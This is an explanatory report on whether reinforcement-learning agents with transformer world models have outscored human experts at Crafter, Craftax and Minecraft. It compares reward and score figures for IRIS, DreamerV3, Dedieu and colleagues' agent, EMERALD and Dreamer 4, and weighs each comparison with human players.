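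## Have transformer world models since beaten people at a rich game?

Yes, since 2025 agents with transformer world models have outscored human experts at one fairly small game, Crafter, a 2D game modelled on Minecraft. However, when the agent gets little practice, humans still score higher on one of the two usual measures. In Minecraft itself, an agent of this kind found a diamond in fewer than 1% of its attempts.

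### After IRIS

The next transformer world models were designed mainly to reduce the transformer's computation. TWM, from 2023, used Transformer-XL, which processes long sequences more efficiently, and its policy could play the real game without running the transformer. STORM, from the same year, compressed each frame into a single randomly sampled code, much like Dreamer's, whereas IRIS used 16 tokens. Δ-IRIS, from 2024, encodes the changes from one frame to the next, which takes fewer tokens because most of the picture stays the same (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*).

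Some world models are built around neither a transformer nor a recurrent network. DIAMOND (2024), whose authors include the three researchers behind IRIS, uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. It works directly on pixels, so it avoids the loss of detail that can come from converting images into a small vocabulary of tokens.

On Atari 100k, Kim and colleagues list interquartile means of 0.561 for STORM and 0.641 for DIAMOND, compared with 0.501 for IRIS and 1 for the human reference. Simulus, a 2025 agent that predicts tokens as IRIS does, reached 0.990, and Kim and colleagues' extension of Simulus reached 1.092. An agent with an approach similar to IRIS's has therefore beaten the human reference on this measure, but in the same simple games that IRIS played.

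### Crafter and its human players

Much of the evidence about richer games comes from Crafter. Hafner (2021) introduced it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* as a simpler and faster game built on the principles of Minecraft. Each game takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 tiles, and the player sees only the nearest few. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and fight off zombies while working through 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. As in Minecraft, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe and a chain of simpler tools. The player earns a reward of 1 the first time they unlock each achievement in a game, and gains or loses a little reward when their health changes.

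Crafter is much richer than Atari, because an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. It's harder to call it large, since it has only 17 actions and crafting a tool takes just one. Hafner meant Crafter to speed up progress towards Minecraft, not to replace it.

Researchers summarise results in Crafter in two ways. If $s_i$ is the percentage of games in which a player unlocks achievement $i$, the reward is essentially the arithmetic mean, and the score is a kind of geometric mean:

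$$R = \frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22} s_i, \qquad S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

Suppose there were only two achievements. A player who unlocked one in 90% of games and never unlocked the other would have a reward of 45% and a score of 8.5%. A player who unlocked each in 45% of games would get 45% on both measures. The score therefore favours players who can do a bit of everything and heavily penalises an agent that never finds a diamond.

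Hafner based the human figures on 100 recorded games by five experts, who had read the instructions and practised for several hours. They earned an average of 14.3 of the 22 points (65.0%), and their score was 50.5%. They unlocked everything in only 5 games, found a diamond in 12 and ate a plant they had grown in 8.

### How Dedieu and colleagues passed the human reward

Dedieu and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Craftax-classic, a much faster near-copy of Crafter. They started with an agent similar to IRIS, allowed a million steps of real play, and made four changes, each added to the ones before.

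| Agent | Reward | Score | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 31.9% | 5.0% | 560 |
| + real play for the policy | 43.4% | 8.9% | 563 |
| + a separate token for each patch | 58.9% | 19.4% | 746 |
| + nearest-neighbour tokens | 65.0% | 25.6% | 1,328 |
| + block teacher forcing | 67.4% | 27.9% | 759 |

The first change Dedieu and colleagues made was to train the policy on real games as well as imagined runs, an old idea known as Dyna. IRIS and DreamerV3 train it only on imagined runs. Dedieu and colleagues also added the imagined runs only after the agent had taken 200,000 real steps, because a policy learns bad habits from a bad simulation. Without this delay, the final agent's reward fell from 67.4% to 33.5%.

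The next two changes are to the tokens. The IRIS encoder processes the whole picture at once, so one token can mix information from several objects. Dedieu and colleagues cut each picture into 81 patches of 7 by 7 pixels and gave each patch its own token. They also replaced the autoencoder with a lookup. The program compares each patch with a stored list of patches and uses the number of the closest match as the token. If nothing is close enough, it adds the patch to the list. Entries never change, so each token keeps the same meaning throughout training, whereas an autoencoder's tokens keep shifting in meaning and the transformer has to keep relearning them.

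This works well partly because Craftax-classic consists of tiles of exactly 7 by 7 pixels, a grid that most commercial games don't have. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the reward dropped by about a third, to 45.6%, though Dedieu and colleagues call the results with other patch sizes competitive.

Block teacher forcing changes how the transformer predicts a frame. IRIS generates the tokens of a new frame one after another. Writing $q$ for frame tokens and $a$ for actions, the usual method learns the first of these probabilities and block teacher forcing the second:

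$$p\left(q^{i}_{t+1} \mid q_{1:t},\, q^{<i}_{t+1},\, a_{1:t}\right) \quad\longrightarrow\quad p\left(q^{i}_{t+1} \mid q_{1:t},\, a_{1:t}\right)$$

The transformer now predicts all 81 tokens at once from the earlier frames and actions. Dedieu and colleagues report that this made the imagined runs more accurate and cut training time by over 40%.

### Is 67.4% better than human?

The final agent earned a higher reward than both humans (65.0%) and DreamerV3 (53.2%). In the version that Dedieu and colleagues published at a conference in July 2025, the agent's reward rose to 69.7%.

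The human score is a weak benchmark, though. Its uncertainty is ±10.5 points, much more than the agent's lead, and the experts seem to have missed easy points. They collected a sapling in 67% of games but planted one in only 24%, although planting takes a single action. They made a wooden pickaxe in every game but a wooden sword in only 45%. Hafner's random player planted saplings more often than the experts did. The experts probably weren't trying to unlock everything. If they had planted whenever they had a sapling and always made the sword, their reward would have been about 69.5%, roughly the same as the agent's.

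The experts' score was far higher than the agent's, at 50.5% against 27.9%, a gap that Dedieu and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison is a bit unfair to the agent, because under Hafner's rules its score covers every game since the start of training, including those it played before it had learned anything, while the humans had finished practising before recording began. But the gap still matters, because an agent that matched the experts on the hardest achievements early enough in training would still get a high score.

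Dedieu and colleagues also built a model-free agent with the same kind of policy, and it reached a reward of 55.5% after 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor. When they trained their best agent only on play imagined by the transformer world model, its reward was 55.0%, no better than the agent with no world model. The world model helped a lot as a supplement to real play, but this is a weaker result than the forecast, which described agents that learn in world models.

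The policy also kept a recurrent memory. Removing it from the model-free agent lowered the reward from 55.5% to 41.8%. The transformer could look back only 20 steps, the most that would fit in the memory of eight high-end graphics processors. The agent therefore relied on the recurrent network for anything older, although linking distant events was supposed to be the transformer's advantage.

### More practice and better predictions

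In a lay summary, Dedieu and colleagues limit their claim to agents that use "limited training data". A transformer world model did better with ten times as much real play. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) presented EMERALD, which they describe as the first method to surpass the human experts at Crafter within 10 million steps. It unlocked all 22 achievements at least once during evaluation. EMERALD represents each frame as a grid of codes, which preserves small details better than Dreamer's single compressed code, and it generates its imagined runs in those codes. Burchi and Timofte also found that their transformer did better than a recurrent version because it captured long-range connections more effectively. This comparison is the most direct support for the forecast's word "replace" in a game of this kind.

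But with enough training, an agent can beat the experts without a world model. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a model-free agent that trained for 10 billion steps on Craftax-classic, ten thousand times the usual number. It received the game state as symbols rather than pixels. After training, it unlocked almost every achievement in each game and found a diamond in 35% of games, about three times the human rate. In *CrafterDojo* (2025), another trained policy beat the human expert on all 22 achievements. The advantage of a world model in Crafter is therefore faster learning, since agents can reach human level with or without one.

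Kim and colleagues reported the best result on the standard million steps in May 2026. They fixed a side effect of block teacher forcing. Suppose a zombie is equally likely to stay on its tile or step to the next one. If the program draws the two tiles independently, a quarter of the imagined futures will contain two zombies and another quarter will contain none. Kim and colleagues added a step that either copies a token from the previous frame or uses a newly generated one for each tile of the new frame. It favours copies to which the transformer assigns a high probability, and it can use each old token only once, so a copied zombie can't end up in two places.

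| Player | Real play | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Several hours' practice | 65.0% | 50.5% |
| DreamerV3 | 1 million steps | 53.2% | 14.5% |
| Dedieu and colleagues, model-free | 1 million steps | 55.5% | 16.8% |
| Dedieu and colleagues, first version | 1 million steps | 67.4% | 27.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | 1 million steps | 72.5% | 35.6% |

Most of the improvement, however, came from the simpler change of giving the transformer each token's row, column and time separately. This raised the reward from 68.6% to 71.9%, while the copying step added only 0.6 points. Even then, the world model predicted the whole next frame correctly only about half the time, and 38% of the time when a creature was in view. The agent is now clearly ahead of the recorded experts on reward but still well behind them on score.

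The full version of Craftax is a better test of the forecast because it adds many more levels, items and enemies, but agents have done poorly at it. After a million steps, Dedieu and colleagues' agent reached 5.4% of the maximum reward with their world model and 4.6% without it, and Kim and colleagues' agent reached 7.1%. Both groups compared their agents only with other agents. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) describes the game as challenging even for expert human players, so 7.1% may be closer to human play than it looks, but it doesn't show that an agent has beaten people.

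### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

DreamerV3 had found diamonds in Minecraft with a recurrent world model. Its successor, Dreamer 4, uses a transformer. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) also changed the task by requiring Dreamer 4 to learn without ever interacting with the game. It had only 2,541 hours of gameplay that contractors had recorded for OpenAI's VPT.

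Training had three stages. First, the transformer learned to predict the video. The program mixed each encoded frame $z_1$ with random noise $z_0$,

$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\,z_1$$

and the transformer learned to recover the original from the noisy version, the earlier frames and the player's actions. To imagine a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four steps. Typical diffusion models need 64 or more. Dreamer 4 is thus both a transformer and a kind of diffusion model, so DIAMOND's approach turned out to be compatible with the forecast's.

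In the second stage, the agent learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining a log. In the third, it started from moments in the recordings and practised by RL inside the world model, which no longer changed. The policy learned from imagined returns much as DreamerV3's did, but with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour.

The transformer handles 256 tokens per frame and up to 192 frames, or about 49,000 frame tokens, compared with at most 340 tokens in IRIS. To limit computation, most of its layers compare tokens only within a frame, and one layer in four compares them with tokens from earlier frames. The model has 2 billion parameters and generates 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

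Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 real hour-long games, using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. The table compares the agent before and after it practiced in imagination.

| Item | Imitation only | After RL in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Planks | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Crafting table | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Stick | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 97.3% | 96.6% |
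| Cobblestone | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Learning in imagination made no real difference to the easy items, but it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes by 12 points. The diamond rate corresponds to seven games out of 1,000, so its exact value means little. The agent also followed a fixed list of tasks during the test, from mining ten logs to using the iron pickaxe, so it didn't have to work out the order of the steps.

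Dreamer 4 took an average of 20.7 minutes to find a diamond, counting only the seven games in which it succeeded. Hafner and colleagues again give the human average as 20 minutes. The human players in the VPT study are a better comparison. In ten minutes, they made an iron pickaxe about twice as often as Dreamer 4 did in an hour, and found a diamond about 20 times as often.

Dreamer 4's world model is more impressive than its play. A person tried 16 tasks inside the simulation, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and 14 worked, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft simulator. When the model was trained with the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it responded to actions nearly as accurately as when it had them all, which suggests that such models could learn mostly from ordinary video.

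Hafner and colleagues argue that recurrent world models like DreamerV3's are fast but hard to scale to such varied data. This is plausible, but they didn't train an agent with a recurrent world model on the same recordings, so their experiment doesn't show whether Minecraft needs a transformer. They list short memory and unreliable inventory predictions as the main faults of their own model. Its context covers 9.6 seconds, six times as long as that of earlier Minecraft simulators, but a search for diamonds takes many minutes. If a simulated player put three iron ingots in the inventory and then walked through a tunnel for ten seconds, the frames that showed the ingots would no longer be in the transformer's context.
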